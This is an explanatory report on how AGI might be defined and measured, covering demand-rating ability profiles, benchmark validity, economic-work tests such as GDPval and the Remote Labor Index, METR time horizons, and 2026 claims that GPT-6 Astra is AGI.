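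OpenAI's GPT-4o used the rubrics to rate 16,108 items from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks, producing nearly 290,000 ratings. Five of the paper's authors checked a sample of 900. Their agreement with each other averaged 0.83, and GPT-4o's agreement with their consensus averaged 0.86, on an index where 0.7 usually counts as good. So different raters can apply the rubrics in much the same way, although people who hadn't helped with the research might agree less.

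Zhou and colleagues then ran 15 models on the items. For each scale, they plotted a model's success rate against the level of demand, fitted a falling logistic curve, and defined the model's ability as the level where the curve drops to 50%. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B solved 62% of the natural science items and has an ability of 4.3 on that scale. If someone repeated the 699 hardest of those items 500 times, its accuracy would drop below 40%, but its ability would still be 4.3 because its success rate at each level wouldn't have changed.

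The profiles also show differences that an overall score hides. Scores on the knowledge scales depended mostly on a model's size. Models that reason at length before answering did better at logic, mathematics and modelling other minds, though the last result is based on only about 300 items.

The abilities are less separate than the profile suggests. Almost no item requires only one ability, so for natural science Zhou and colleagues used the 3,785 items on which no other demand was higher. Another demand could still be equally high, so a model that fails an item at level 4 for both science and logic may have failed because of the logic.

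The top of the scale is also weak. The battery has few good items at level 5, and half the weight in each fitted curve comes from an artificial point at level 20, where Zhou and colleagues set success to zero. If a model still does well at level 5, its estimated ability depends a lot on that point. Zhou and colleagues propose extending the scales to level 10, and models released since early 2025 have made this extension more urgent.

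### How well the ratings predict success

In principle, a system's performance can be predicted from its ability profile and an item's demands alone. If its abilities are (1, 2, 4, 2) and the item demands (0, 4, 1, 0), the system will probably fail, because its second ability is 2 and the item needs 4. In their main experiment, Zhou and colleagues instead trained a random forest for each model, a more flexible statistical predictor that combines many decision trees, using the items' ratings and the model's record of successes and failures. The results are therefore direct evidence that the ratings are useful, but only indirect evidence for the ability profiles.

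Zhou and colleagues measured predictive accuracy with AUROC, the chance that the predictor gave a randomly chosen item the model solved a higher probability of success than a randomly chosen item it failed. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The rival predictor is a small language model that they trained on the text of the questions. The averages give more weight to the more accurate of the 15 models.

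| What the predictor hadn't seen | Demand ratings | Rival trained on question text |
|---|---|---|
| The items | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| The whole task | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| The whole benchmark | 0.75 | 0.69 |

The ratings help most on unfamiliar material, which is what general scales are for. Still, an AUROC of 0.75 means the predictor misorders about one pair in four. For OpenAI's o1, the most accurate model in the experiment, the AUROC on new benchmarks was 0.71.

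Microsoft describes the method as about 88% accurate on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. The closest figures in the 2025 preprint are AUROCs of 0.88 and 0.87, which are not percentages of correct predictions. Those figures apply to new items from tasks the predictor had already seen. On entirely new tasks, the AUROCs were 0.85 and 0.84.

Good predictions also don't show that these are the right 18 scales. The random forest did almost as well with only six of them, and the ADeLe Team says that the initial choice of abilities matters little for prediction as long as researchers test how well the chosen set predicts. The choice matters much more for a definition of AGI, because under a conjunctive rule, adding or dropping one ability can change whether a system qualifies.

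### From profiles to workplace tasks

Prunty and colleagues adapted the method in August 2026 to estimate which office and manual tasks suit which AI systems. Their battery has 19,535 items from 22 existing benchmarks. GPT-4o and Google's Gemini 3 Flash separately rated each item for 18 abilities. The researchers dropped two abilities, attention and remembering planned actions, because the two models' ratings hardly agreed.

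They merged the remaining 16 into eight dimensions, because benchmark items that demand one ability often demand certain others too. This doesn't show that a system with one of these abilities tends to have the others.

A typical item draws on several dimensions at once, so the model needs a rule for how they combine. Write mₖ for the system's margin on dimension k, which is its ability minus the item's demand. The chance of success is

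P = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)), where z = α − (1/τ) × ln((e^(−τm₁) + … + e^(−τm_K)) / K)

Here K is the number of dimensions the item demands, α is a constant, and τ sets how much the weakest dimension limits the result. Suppose α is 0, an item needs two abilities, and the system exceeds the demand on one by 3 levels but falls short on the other by 1.

| Rule | τ | Combined margin | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|---|
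| Plain average | Close to 0 | 1 | 73% |
| Soft minimum | 1 | −0.3 | 42% |
| Strict minimum | Infinite | −1 | 27% |

Prunty and colleagues chose τ = 1. With that value, their method recovered well the abilities they had assigned to 20 simulated systems. As they acknowledge, this couldn't show whether real tasks work the same way, because the simulated systems followed the rule that the method assumes. The exercise therefore doesn't help us choose between a compensatory and a conjunctive threshold.

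They profiled six systems from Google and OpenAI, most of them small or inexpensive versions such as GPT-4o mini.

| Dimension | Average estimate |
|---|---|
| Semantic memory (facts) | 5.6 |
| Social cognition | 4.1 |
| Language | 4.0 |
| Combining and controlling information | 3.7 |
| Episodic memory (past events) | 3.2 |
| Planning and mental simulation | 2.0 |
| Instrumental reasoning | 1.2 |
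| Object permanence (tracking things out of sight) | 0.3 |

The six profiles had very similar shapes. The strongest system, Gemini 3.1 Pro, stood out mainly in planning, where it reached 4.3, compared with 2.4 for the next best system.

These numbers can't be read as human levels, because raising all the abilities and lowering α by the same amount leaves every prediction unchanged. The data therefore determine the differences between abilities but not their absolute levels. Prunty and colleagues intended level 1 to be a demand that most adults could meet, but for this reason a 0.3 for object permanence doesn't establish a severe disability. The 5.6 for factual memory is also an extrapolation, since no item in the battery reached level 5 on any dimension. The models were also tested without tools, and a harness that recorded where things were would supply much of the missing object permanence.

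To find out what work requires, Prunty and colleagues surveyed 410 employees in six broad kinds of job. Each chose the five most important activities in their role and, for each activity, divided 100 points among the five abilities they considered most essential. A system's suitability for an activity is the geometric mean of its ability levels, weighted by these points.

The abilities here are exponentials of the levels in the table, so their geometric mean amounts to a weighted average of the levels and doesn't penalise weaknesses as a geometric mean usually does. With equal weights, a system at level 1 for planning and 5 for knowledge is as suitable as one at level 3 for both. This is much more forgiving than the rule for single items. Gemini 3.1 Pro came first for all 18 activities, from coding to building rapport, partly because employees gave planning, knowledge and language a lot of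 weight for almost every activity.

The survey measured how important an ability is to a task, not how much of it the task demands. Planning may be the most important ability for organising a team lunch, even though the lunch requires little of it. So the scores can rank systems for a task without showing whether any of them can do it. Prunty and colleagues recommend using the scores only to choose where to run a trial.

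### Whether a test measures the same thing in a model

A test has construct validity to the degree that it measures the ability it is named after. The ADeLe Team used the demand ratings to check 14 AI benchmarks, comparing the abilities each benchmark's designers meant to measure with the ones its items cover. The best result was 40%, for a set of university science problems called SciBench, and nine of the 14 scored zero. The standard is strict, because a benchmark with too narrow a range of difficulty doesn't count as measuring an ability even if every item requires it. But the mismatches are real. For example, designers used questions from a civil service exam to test logic, but those questions also demand a good deal of several other abilities.

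Even a test that is highly valid for people can be invalid for a model. In a digit span test, an examiner reads out digits at about one per second and the person repeats them. Most adults can repeat about seven. Psychologists use the test to measure short-term and working memory because the person has only memory to rely on. A language model receives the digits as text, which stays in its context while it answers. It can repeat far more than seven by copying them, so its score is very weak evidence of how well it keeps track of information while working on something else. Letting people read the digits from a page would make the conditions equal, but then the test would measure copying in both.

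Comparing people and AI on an ability requires measurement invariance, which means that the test measures the same ability in the same way in both groups. In item response theory, a person and an AI system with the same θ must have the same chance of solving each item:

P(correct | θ, person) = P(correct | θ, AI system)

So each item needs the same a and b for both. Suppose two kinds of item measure working memory equally well in people, and both have a = 1 and b = 1. One asks for nine digits in order. The other describes a dinner at which guests keep swapping seats and asks who ends up where. A model solves 98% of the digit items and 27% of the seating items. Rearranging the formula gives its ability:

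θ = b + ln(P / (1 − P))

The digit items put the model at 1 + 3.9 = 4.9, far above almost any person, and the seating items put it at 1 − 1.0 = 0, exactly average. The midpoint of about 2.4 predicts 81% on both kinds of item, which is badly wrong for each. The model is better than people at repeating digits and no better than average at tracking guests, so no single number can describe how its working memory compares with ours.

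Researchers could test for invariance by giving the same items to many people and many models, then estimating the items' difficulties separately for each group. Items with matching difficulties could anchor a shared scale. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Prunty and colleagues tested people on their items. Prunty and colleagues want to, and they argue that the rated demands aren't specific to any one kind of agent. They also concede that the ratings describe what a task demands of a human, while an AI system may do the task another way. For example, human programmers depend heavily on planning and practised routines, but Prunty and colleagues think current AI often succeeds at coding through statistical pattern matching.

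The predictions in Zhou and colleagues' experiment are some evidence for a shared scale. Ratings based on human ideas of difficulty couldn't predict which items a model would fail if those ideas were unrelated to what is hard for models. The predictions are weak evidence of invariance, though, because the random forest learned a separate relationship between demands and success for each model.

### Whether AI abilities group as human ones do

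Several researchers have applied factor analysis, the method behind CHC theory's list of abilities, to language models, treating each model as one test-taker. An early attempt, *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell, Hao and colleagues, 2023), found three factors, which the ADeLe Team lists as reasoning, comprehension and language modelling. Tasks that seemed to need the same ability tended to correlate most strongly, much as in people. But language modelling, the skill of predicting the next word of a text, has no obvious counterpart in a human test battery.

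Ilić and Gignac (2023) found a single general factor in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) also reported a single general factor, which explained 75% of the variance in 156 models' scores on ten widely used benchmarks. Every benchmark had a loading above 0.76 on this factor, which implies a correlation of at least 0.58 between any two benchmarks.

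A general factor like this may partly reflect how big and how recent the models are. If we tested children aged 5 to 15 together, vocabulary, arithmetic and running speed would all correlate strongly, because older children do better at all three. The correlations would be much weaker among ten-year-olds alone. A set of models of different sizes and generations resembles the mixed-age group. The ADeLe Team adds that the results depend on which models and benchmarks are available.

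The ADeLe Team also thinks it is inconsistent to say that models have only one to three underlying abilities and that their profiles are jagged, but three invented models show that both can be true.

| | Facts | Planning | Object permanence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Newer model | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Newest model | 7 | 3 | 2 |

The three abilities correlate perfectly, so a single factor explains every difference between the models. Yet each model is five levels better at facts than at object permanence. Factor analysis misses a weakness that all the models have, just as it misses capacities that all people share. The similar shapes that Prunty and colleagues found fit this pattern. A strong general factor in AI can therefore coexist with severe weaknesses in the best systems.

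*Can the capability of Large Language Models be described by human ability?* (2025) grouped benchmarks by models' results and compared the groups with a human classification. It found that abilities that are similar in people don't necessarily group together in models, and that the pattern changed with model size. This supports the doubt about using human groupings of abilities to score AI, as the AGI score does.

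### Performance and competence

In *Performance vs. competence in human–machine comparisons* (2020), the psychologist Chaz Firestone applied his field's old distinction between performance, which is what someone does on a test, and competence, the underlying capacity that the test may fail to reveal. A baby who doesn't reach for a hidden toy may know where it is but be unable to plan the movement. Firestone argued that before we conclude people and machines differ in what they can do, we should put comparable limits on both and give each a version of the task that suits it.

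Two of the models that Zhou and colleagues tested, OpenAI's Babbage-002 and Davinci-002, solved only 10% and 16% of the items. They often repeated the question instead of answering it, because OpenAI hadn't trained them to follow instructions, so their scores probably understate their ability. Scores can also overstate ability. Prunty and colleagues warn that a model may pass a theory-of-mind test by matching it to similar tests in its training data, without working out what anyone believes.

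A natural reply is that defining AGI by results requires measuring only performance. A company that wants a contract translated doesn't care whether the system understands it as a lawyer does, as long as the translation is good. Likewise, "no remaining human advantage" is a claim about who scores higher under stated conditions, so a system can meet it using an unfamiliar method.

This reply works if testers try the system on the tasks the definition covers. It doesn't work for most capability profiles, which use a few tests to represent an ability and then use that ability to represent thousands of untested tasks. A model that passed the Sally-Anne test from memory could fail when a colleague misunderstood an email. Competence matters because it would make success on the test carry over to the email. Anyone who prefers to define AGI by results alone has to show that success on the tests carries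 over to the untested tasks, or test the system on the work itself.

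## Paid work as the list of tasks

Another way to define AGI is by paid work. Employers have already divided work into jobs and put a price on it, so nobody has to derive a list of tasks from psychology. OpenAI's Charter (2018) defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work", but the company's *Our vision for the future of AGI* describes it as "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", without mentioning work. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* (2026) reports that the company's new principles put less emphasis on AGI altogether.

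The Charter contains no list of work and no rule for counting it. Todd reads it as requiring that you would rather hire an AI than a person for almost any job. That is much stricter than "most", which usually means more than half. "Highly autonomous" adds another condition, which excludes a system that writes excellent reports only when an expert corrects its drafts.

### More than half of what?

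"Most work" could mean most tasks, hours, wages or occupations. Suppose that in an economy of 100 people who all work the same hours, an AI system outperforms people at everything the programmers and lawyers do, and at nothing the others do.

| Occupation | Workers | Hourly wage | Different tasks | Is the AI better? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programmers | 20 | $60 | 16 | Yes |
| Lawyers | 10 | $100 | 20 | Yes |
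| Electricians | 15 | $40 | 12 | No |
| Carers | 35 | $20 | 8 | No |
| Cleaners | 20 | $15 | 4 | No |

Programmers and lawyers account for 60% of the tasks (36 of 60) and 58% of the wages ($2,200 of the $3,800 employers pay per hour), but only 40% of the occupations and 30% of the hours. So the system is an AGI if "most" refers to tasks or wages, but not if it refers to occupations or hours.

Wages seem closest to "economically valuable", but they leave out unpaid work, such as looking after one's own children, and they count an hour of a lawyer's time five times as much as an hour of a carer's. Occupations are awkward to count because real systems are better at some tasks in a job than at others. A system that did 90% of the tasks in every occupation better than people would outperform them at most tasks, but it couldn't fully take over any occupation. The Forecasting Research Institute's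 definition settles this by setting a required share of tasks within each occupation, but the Charter leaves it open.

### GDPval: experts compare results blind

OpenAI later built *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test of economically valuable work. It covers the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, OpenAI chose the occupations with the highest total wages, provided that at least 60% of the job was digital. Workers in the resulting 44 occupations together earn $3 trillion a year. Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote 1,320 tasks based on their own work. The tasks take an expert about seven hours on average. In one, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a price quote that meets World Health Organization standards.

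Another expert from the same occupation grades each task by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled results, which takes over an hour. An AI system's score is the share of comparisons in which its result beats or ties the professional's. The first results covered 220 tasks, five for each occupation. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 led with 47.6%, and GPT-5 scored 39%. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 74% by February 2026 (60% wins and 14% ties), according to Brand and Burnham's review for Epoch AI, *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026).

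A score of 74% means that in 74% of comparisons, a grader thought the AI's result was at least as good as one expert's, not that AI can do 74% of the work in these occupations. Other experts might have done better, so even a score of 100% wouldn't show that nobody in the occupation had an advantage. The graders also agree with each other only 71% of the time. When Patwardhan and colleagues asked more experts to look at the tasks GPT-5 had lost, 23% of the ratings favoured GPT-5. About 3% of its losses were catastrophic, a category that includes wrong diagnoses and insults to customers. That is close to 2% of all its work, which could stop an employer from leaving it unsupervised even if its typical result were excellent.

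The tasks are also more clearly defined than the work in a job. Each one comes with all the necessary information, and the system can't ask questions. In a separate experiment, the researchers cut the instructions to less than half their length by leaving out details such as where to find the data. GPT-5 did worse, mainly because it struggled to work out the missing context. GDPval also excludes physical work, communication with other people, and tasks that depend heavily on unwritten know-how.

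According to the Argentine news site Infobae, the company Artificial Analysis changed the scale of GDPval-AA, its newer version of the test, in September 2026, anchoring it to an AI model instead of a human professional. The new scale works for ranking AI models, but one model's lead over another doesn't show whether either is ahead of a professional.

### The Remote Labor Index: whole freelance projects

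*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) uses completed freelance projects. Most came from freelancers on the hiring site Upwork, who sold the researchers samples of their past work. The 240 projects include 3D product models, architectural plans, animated adverts, music and data analysis. They took the professionals a mean of 29 hours and cost a mean of $633, with medians of 11.5 hours and $200.

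The AI gets the client's brief and files and must deliver the whole project. Three people compare its work with the professional's. The AI's work passes if a majority judge it at least as good and think a reasonable client would accept it. The evaluators agreed 94% of the time, but this is limited evidence that their judgments are reliable, because nearly every project failed and rejecting everything would also have produced high agreement.

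At launch in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, completed 2.5% of the projects and GPT-5 completed 1.7%. Many failures were basic. About 18% of the deliveries included corrupted files, and some videos lasted 8 seconds instead of 8 minutes. Within about eight months the best score had risen to 15.8%, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Opus 4.8 scored 8.3% and GPT-5.5 scored 6.3%. (The Decoder gives Fable 5 a slightly higher 16.1%.)

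Some of this increase probably came from a better harness. Brand and Burnham report that the original runs were limited to one hour and had little of the relevant software. The newer models had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second AI agent that criticised the work until it approved the result or the budget ran out.

The index also shows that models can rank differently by money earned than by tasks completed. When the index launched, xAI's Grok 4 completed 2.1% of the projects, slightly more than GPT-5, but the projects it completed were worth $858 and GPT-5's were worth $1,180, out of a possible $143,991. With so few successes, one valuable project can change the order.

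### How one model can score 71% and 2.5%

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Documents, spreadsheets and slides | 3D models, designs, video and audio |
| Source of the tasks | Experts devised them from their own work | Mostly finished freelance projects |
| Average human time | About 7 hours | 29 hours |
| GPT-5 | 39% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 71% | 2.5% |

The kind of output seems to explain much of the difference. Language models have been trained far more on text than on 3D design, and a freelancer's client can reject a whole animation because the pictures don't match the sound. Checking this work is hard for AI too. On one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a bathroom from an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. The Center for AI Safety tried an AI judge, which passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed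 6.3%.

The length of the projects probably explains less of the gap than the medium does, because AI success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects take humans longer. Length could still matter, since a system has to get every part of a project right and small chances of failure add up, as they do under a conjunctive rule.

Neither score measures how much paid work AI can do. GDPval chose occupations by their total wages but then gave each one the same number of tasks, so an occupation with a million workers counts as much as one with a hundred thousand. The Remote Labor Index covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leaves out teamwork, tutoring and anything else that requires talking to a client. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that an AI could score 100% and still do worse than people at the work they excluded. Brand and Burnham expect that AI with high scores on tests like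 these will lead people to do more planning, delegating and checking, but they don't expect such scores to show that AI can do whole jobs.

Snorkel AI's *Agents' Last Exam v1.1* is a more recent test of professional work, covering models from autumn 2026. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led with 45.9% of the 122 public tasks passed, and GPT-6 Astra passed 42.6%. We can't tell from these pass rates whether models or professionals have the advantage without also knowing how often professionals would pass.

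### Human time as a common unit

It is hard to compare the work of fixing a bug with that of finding a security flaw without measuring how long each takes a person. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a paper from METR, uses this measure to define a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long a task takes a person when the model has a 50% chance of completing it. The horizon doesn't measure how long the model works, since AI systems are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

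METR's current set has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt them, and METR takes an average of their successful times. It then fits a curve to each model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here P is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the 50% horizon, and β is how sharply P falls as tasks get longer. This is essentially item response theory with the logarithm of human time in place of an item's difficulty. Early GPT-4 had a horizon of about four minutes, and Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, had a horizon of about 12 hours.

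*Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* (2025), an analysis of METR's results, argues that the clear trend suggests the horizon measures something real. It also calls human time a "common currency" for very different tasks. Human time is a practical measure too, because a manager can understand what a four-hour task is without knowing item response theory, and one scale can run from a few seconds to several days.

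But human time can only stand in for difficulty if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) tested this on METR's data by estimating each task's difficulty from the AI results and plotting it against human time. Difficulty rises with human time overall, but is almost flat between about 2 and 30 minutes. A model therefore needs much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases and look equal on METR's chart.

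The relationship between how long a task takes a person and whether models can do it can disappear on a wider range of work, as it does on the Remote Labor Index. Models still can't transcribe music, which is quick for a skilled professional, but they can finish some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. Horizons also differ between fields. In a post on the limits of its method, METR (2026) reports that they are 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve using a computer by sight than for software and research tasks.

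The measured human time also depends on who does the task. METR's professionals start each task without any background, like a new hire, and an engineer who already knows the code could be much faster. Failed attempts don't count towards the human time, so the horizon compares a model with the length of a task, not with how often people succeed at it. If a model succeeds at half of the eight-hour tasks, we still don't know whether professionals would succeed at more.

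### The gap between 50% and 80%

Few employers would accept a worker who fails half the time. To find the 80% horizon, set P to 0.8 and solve for t:

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

For Claude Opus 4.6, this cuts the horizon from about 12 hours to 70 minutes. These figures imply a β of about 0.6, which gives a 98% horizon of about one minute on the same curve. The one-minute figure is mostly a product of the formula. METR says that some tasks aren't worth automating below a 98% success rate, but it doesn't publish horizons at such high levels because measuring them would take far more tasks. A 99% horizon would require about 300 very different tasks in each range of lengths, with almost no marking errors.

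The curve's shape can even lower a model's 50% horizon when its performance improves. In March, METR (2026) recalculated Opus 4.6's horizons as if the model had succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because without the failures on easy tasks, the fitted curve dropped more steeply and crossed 50% earlier. Its 80% horizon nearly doubled, to over two hours.

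The 50% in a 50% horizon is also an average over tasks, and a model's success rate on individual tasks can be much higher or lower. GPT-5's horizon is 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeds at about a third, always fails at another third, and has mixed results on the rest, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. An employer who could identify the first group in advance could safely give those tasks to the model. Running the model again on a task from the second group would not help.

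### Why METR distrusts its longest estimates

In May 2026 METR added Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and, on the same day, a notice that measurements above 16 hours "are unreliable with our current task suite". This is because the suite has too few long tasks. METR (2026) counts only 31 of its 228 tasks at eight hours or longer, and none takes more than 30 hours. A horizon near the top of that range depends on the model's results on a few tasks and on the shape of the fitted curve.

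A few tasks can greatly change a model's measured horizon. Opus 4.6's 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes on all the tasks but 7 hours 11 minutes on the ones METR keeps private. Most of the difference came from five public machine-learning tasks that the model did very well on. Anthropic told METR that it hadn't trained the model on them, and METR thinks the model is probably just good at this kind of task.

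The human times are uncertain too. METR estimates that 80% of individual human attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length. For 29% of the tasks, METR has no usable human times and relies on an expert's judgement, which is within a factor of four about 80% of the time. Because these estimates are noisy, the tasks that appear longest probably include many whose length METR has overestimated, which pushes up the best models' horizons. One attempt to correct for this suggested reducing those horizons by about 30%, but METR couldn't rule out anything from no change to a 60% reduction.

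This uncertainty matters much less for the long-term trend. If every horizon were wrong by a factor of two, the rise from minutes to hours would still be obvious. But testing whether a system can do a week's work requires tasks that take a week, and METR doesn't have any.

### Better, cheaper, or comparatively better

People's advantage over AI can be better results, lower cost, or what economists call comparative advantage. An AI system can remove one of these and leave the others.

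The tests above mostly measure who produces better results. The cost of a result depends partly on quality, because somebody has to check the AI's work and redo it when it isn't good enough. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated the expected cost of trying a model once and, if necessary, having an expert do the task:

cost = M + R + (1 − w) × H

M is the cost of running the model, R the cost of checking its work, H the cost of an expert doing the task, and w the chance that the model's work is good enough. An expert cost $361 per task on average, and checking cost $86. GPT-5 was 474 times cheaper than an expert if nobody checked its work, but only 1.18 times cheaper if an expert checked and repaired it. GPT-5 was 1.63 times cheaper if the expert kept asking it to try again until the result was good enough.

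The model costs so little to run that we can ignore that cost, so using it saves money on average only if w is above about 86/361, or 24%. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the work more expensive. With the same checking costs, a model that succeeded 74% of the time would roughly halve the cost. The calculation leaves out the cost of checking the expert's work, so it may understate the savings, but it also leaves out the cost of a catastrophic mistake.

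Comparative advantage depends on what each worker gives up to do a task. Suppose that in an hour an AI system can do 100 analyses or 20 interviews, while a person can do one analysis or one interview. The AI is better at both. But it gives up five analyses for each interview it does, while the person gives up only one. The person therefore has a comparative advantage in interviews.

If a company needs 20 interviews and as many analyses as possible, an hour of work from each of them produces these results:

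| Who does what | Interviews | Analyses |
|---|---|---|
| The AI does 20 interviews and the person does an analysis | 20 | 1 |
| The AI does 19 interviews and 5 analyses, and the person does an interview | 20 | 5 |

The company is better off assigning the interview to the person, even though the AI could do it 20 times as fast. This is a good reply to the claim that people will have nothing useful to do once AI is better at everything, but it doesn't show that the work will pay enough to live on.

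The person's hour saves the company three minutes of the AI's time. If an hour of the AI costs $10, those three minutes cost 50 cents, so the company has no reason to pay the person more than 50 cents an hour. In general, if an hour of the AI costs c, the most that a person can earn in competition with it is

highest wage = c × (person's output per hour / AI's output per hour)

for the task where that ratio is largest. Here the ratio is 1/20 for interviews and 1/100 for analyses. If computing power were so scarce that an hour of the AI cost $500, the limit would be $25. If companies could add more copies of the AI cheaply, it could fall to a few cents. Nothing in the argument keeps it above a legal minimum wage or the price of food.

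The gain would also disappear if explaining the job to the person and checking the interview took more than three minutes of the AI's time. The company would then do better without the person, even if the person worked for free. The example assumes that the person's interview is as good as the AI's.

Workers might instead move to new jobs that AI can't yet do. Mazeika and colleagues point out that people who once did calculations for a living could retrain for work that calculators couldn't do, but an AI general enough to do all current remote work could probably learn the new jobs too. If it did, workers would lose the protection of being better than AI at something, though they would keep their comparative advantage.

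Comparative advantage is a poor test of whether AI has reached AGI. Humans nearly always have one, because it disappears only if the AI is better by exactly the same factor at every task. Someone who says that people will always have an advantage may mean a comparative advantage, and may still agree that AI produces better results at everything.

### When buyers want a person

Buyers value some tasks partly because a human does them. People still watch human chess players although computers play much better, and a mourner might not want a eulogy from a machine, however well written. Todd's list of economically important tasks that AI might take over excludes those whose value depends largely on a human doing them, such as certain kinds of art.

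Whether to count tasks that by definition only a human can do depends on what the definition of AGI is for. If it describes what an AI system can do, these tasks don't belong in the list. An AI can't be a human chess player however well it plays, so including them would make "no remaining human advantage" false by definition, without revealing any weakness in the system. If the question is whether people will still have paid work, leaving them out would miss some of the jobs most likely to survive.

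It is hard to decide which tasks qualify. Patients may prefer human therapists simply because they are human, or because human therapists notice things that the AI misses, which is an advantage in results. Someone who wanted to call a system an AGI could assume the first reason and drop therapy from the list. To check, testers could have patients talk by text to a therapist or an AI and tell only one group which it was, provided that everyone had agreed to take part on those terms. If human therapists did better even when patients didn't know, therapy should stay on the list. A human lead that appeared only when patients knew would be evidence of a preference, although the preference could itself affect how well the treatment works.

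These preferences also affect what counts as "most" work under the Charter. In the invented economy, suppose competition from the AI pushes the pay of programmers and lawyers down to $10 an hour, while families insist on human carers and other wages stay the same. The work that the AI does better than humans would fall from 58% of all wages to 16%, so the system would no longer be an AGI if the definition counted current wages. A definition based on wages should therefore use wages from a fixed date, before AI had much effect on them.

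## The claim that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, set against the definitions

On 3 September 2026 Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, presented GPT-6 Astra as the start of "the AGI era". According to Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era*, he expected people to date the creation of AGI to about this time, "and I think it might be about this model". In an interview he said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." Jensen Huang, who runs the chip company Nvidia, said the same month that "AGI has arrived". The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), which quotes both men, points out that neither gave a definition, a test or a threshold.

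Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, lists earlier serious claims that AGI had arrived, made in April 2025, December 2025 and February 2026. Other serious people still thought it was a decade or more away.

Several people disagreed in September too. Greg Kamradt, the president of ARC Prize, called Astra the best model his foundation had tested but declined to call it AGI. The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus answered Huang with ten tasks that Marcus and the policy researcher Miles Brundage had proposed as a test. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy, doctoral researchers at Stanford, questioned how OpenAI had reported Astra's scores.

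Brockman's remark at the launch is partly a forecast of what people will call AGI in a few years, so no test result can refute it today. It could turn out right because Astra was a turning point, or only because people came to use the term more loosely.

### What Astra has passed, failed and never taken

The AGI Society, which runs a conference series and a journal on AGI, published its report on 10 September. It found no generally accepted test, so it assessed Astra against many tests and frameworks that researchers have proposed since Alan Turing's Imitation Game. The table compares some of the main ones with the public evidence.

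| Test | What a pass takes | Public evidence on Astra | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation Game | Conversation that judges can't tell from a person's | Results from earlier GPT models | No direct run |
| Lovelace Test | A creation that the system's designers can't account for | Results from earlier GPT models | No direct run |
| Wozniak Coffee Test | Making coffee in a stranger's kitchen | Nothing with a robot body | Apparently never run |
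| Nilsson Employment Test | Doing ordinary human jobs | Samples of professional tasks | Partly run |
| Marcus and Brundage's tasks | At least eight out of ten | No full set of results | Apparently never run |
| AGI score | 100 points on ten abilities | No published score; GPT-5 got 57 | Apparently never run |
| ARC-AGI-3 | No pass mark for AGI | 62.7% or 99.9%, depending on the harness | Human baseline beaten with one harness |
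| Levels of AGI | Median skilled adult on most tasks, for Competent AGI | No agreed list of tasks | Impossible to run as it stands |
| METR's time horizon | No pass mark for AGI | Too few long tasks in the suite | No verdict possible |

Astra hasn't clearly failed any of these tests, but that is mostly because nobody has run the ones that have a pass mark.

For the Imitation Game and the Lovelace Test, the AGI Society relies on "prior GPT evidence", which assumes that a newer model can do whatever an older one could. That is usually reasonable, but Artificial Analysis, an independent model-testing company, found that Astra did worse than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, at customer support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. Astra would probably still pass a short Imitation Game, though running the test would take little effort and give much better evidence. The Lovelace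 Test's result depends on how strict the examiner is. Nobody can trace most outputs of a large neural network back to its designers' decisions, so a generous examiner could pass almost any modern model. A strict one could fail the same models by arguing that their designers chose the training process and can therefore account for every output in general terms.

The coffee test needs a robot. OpenAI has tested Astra in fields such as programming, browsing and science, but not on controlling a robot. The lack of a result matters only if AGI has to include physical skills, and Morris and colleagues, like many others, say it doesn't.

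Marcus and Brundage fixed a list of ten tasks and the required share in advance, and described eight successes as strong evidence for the "G" in AGI. Morris and colleagues left the share open by writing "most". Fixing both makes the proposal unusually easy to apply, but a system could pass after failing two tasks completely, so people could still have a large advantage on a fifth of the list.

The definition Astra is most likely to fail is the Forecasting Research Institute's, which isn't in the table. It requires a system to beat the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of tasks in every non-physical occupation. OpenAI reports that Astra scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether agents can complete multi-step business workflows. Without a human baseline, this score doesn't prove that Astra fails the definition, since professionals might also fail many of these workflows.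 But it would be surprising if a system that fails more than half of them met that standard in every occupation.

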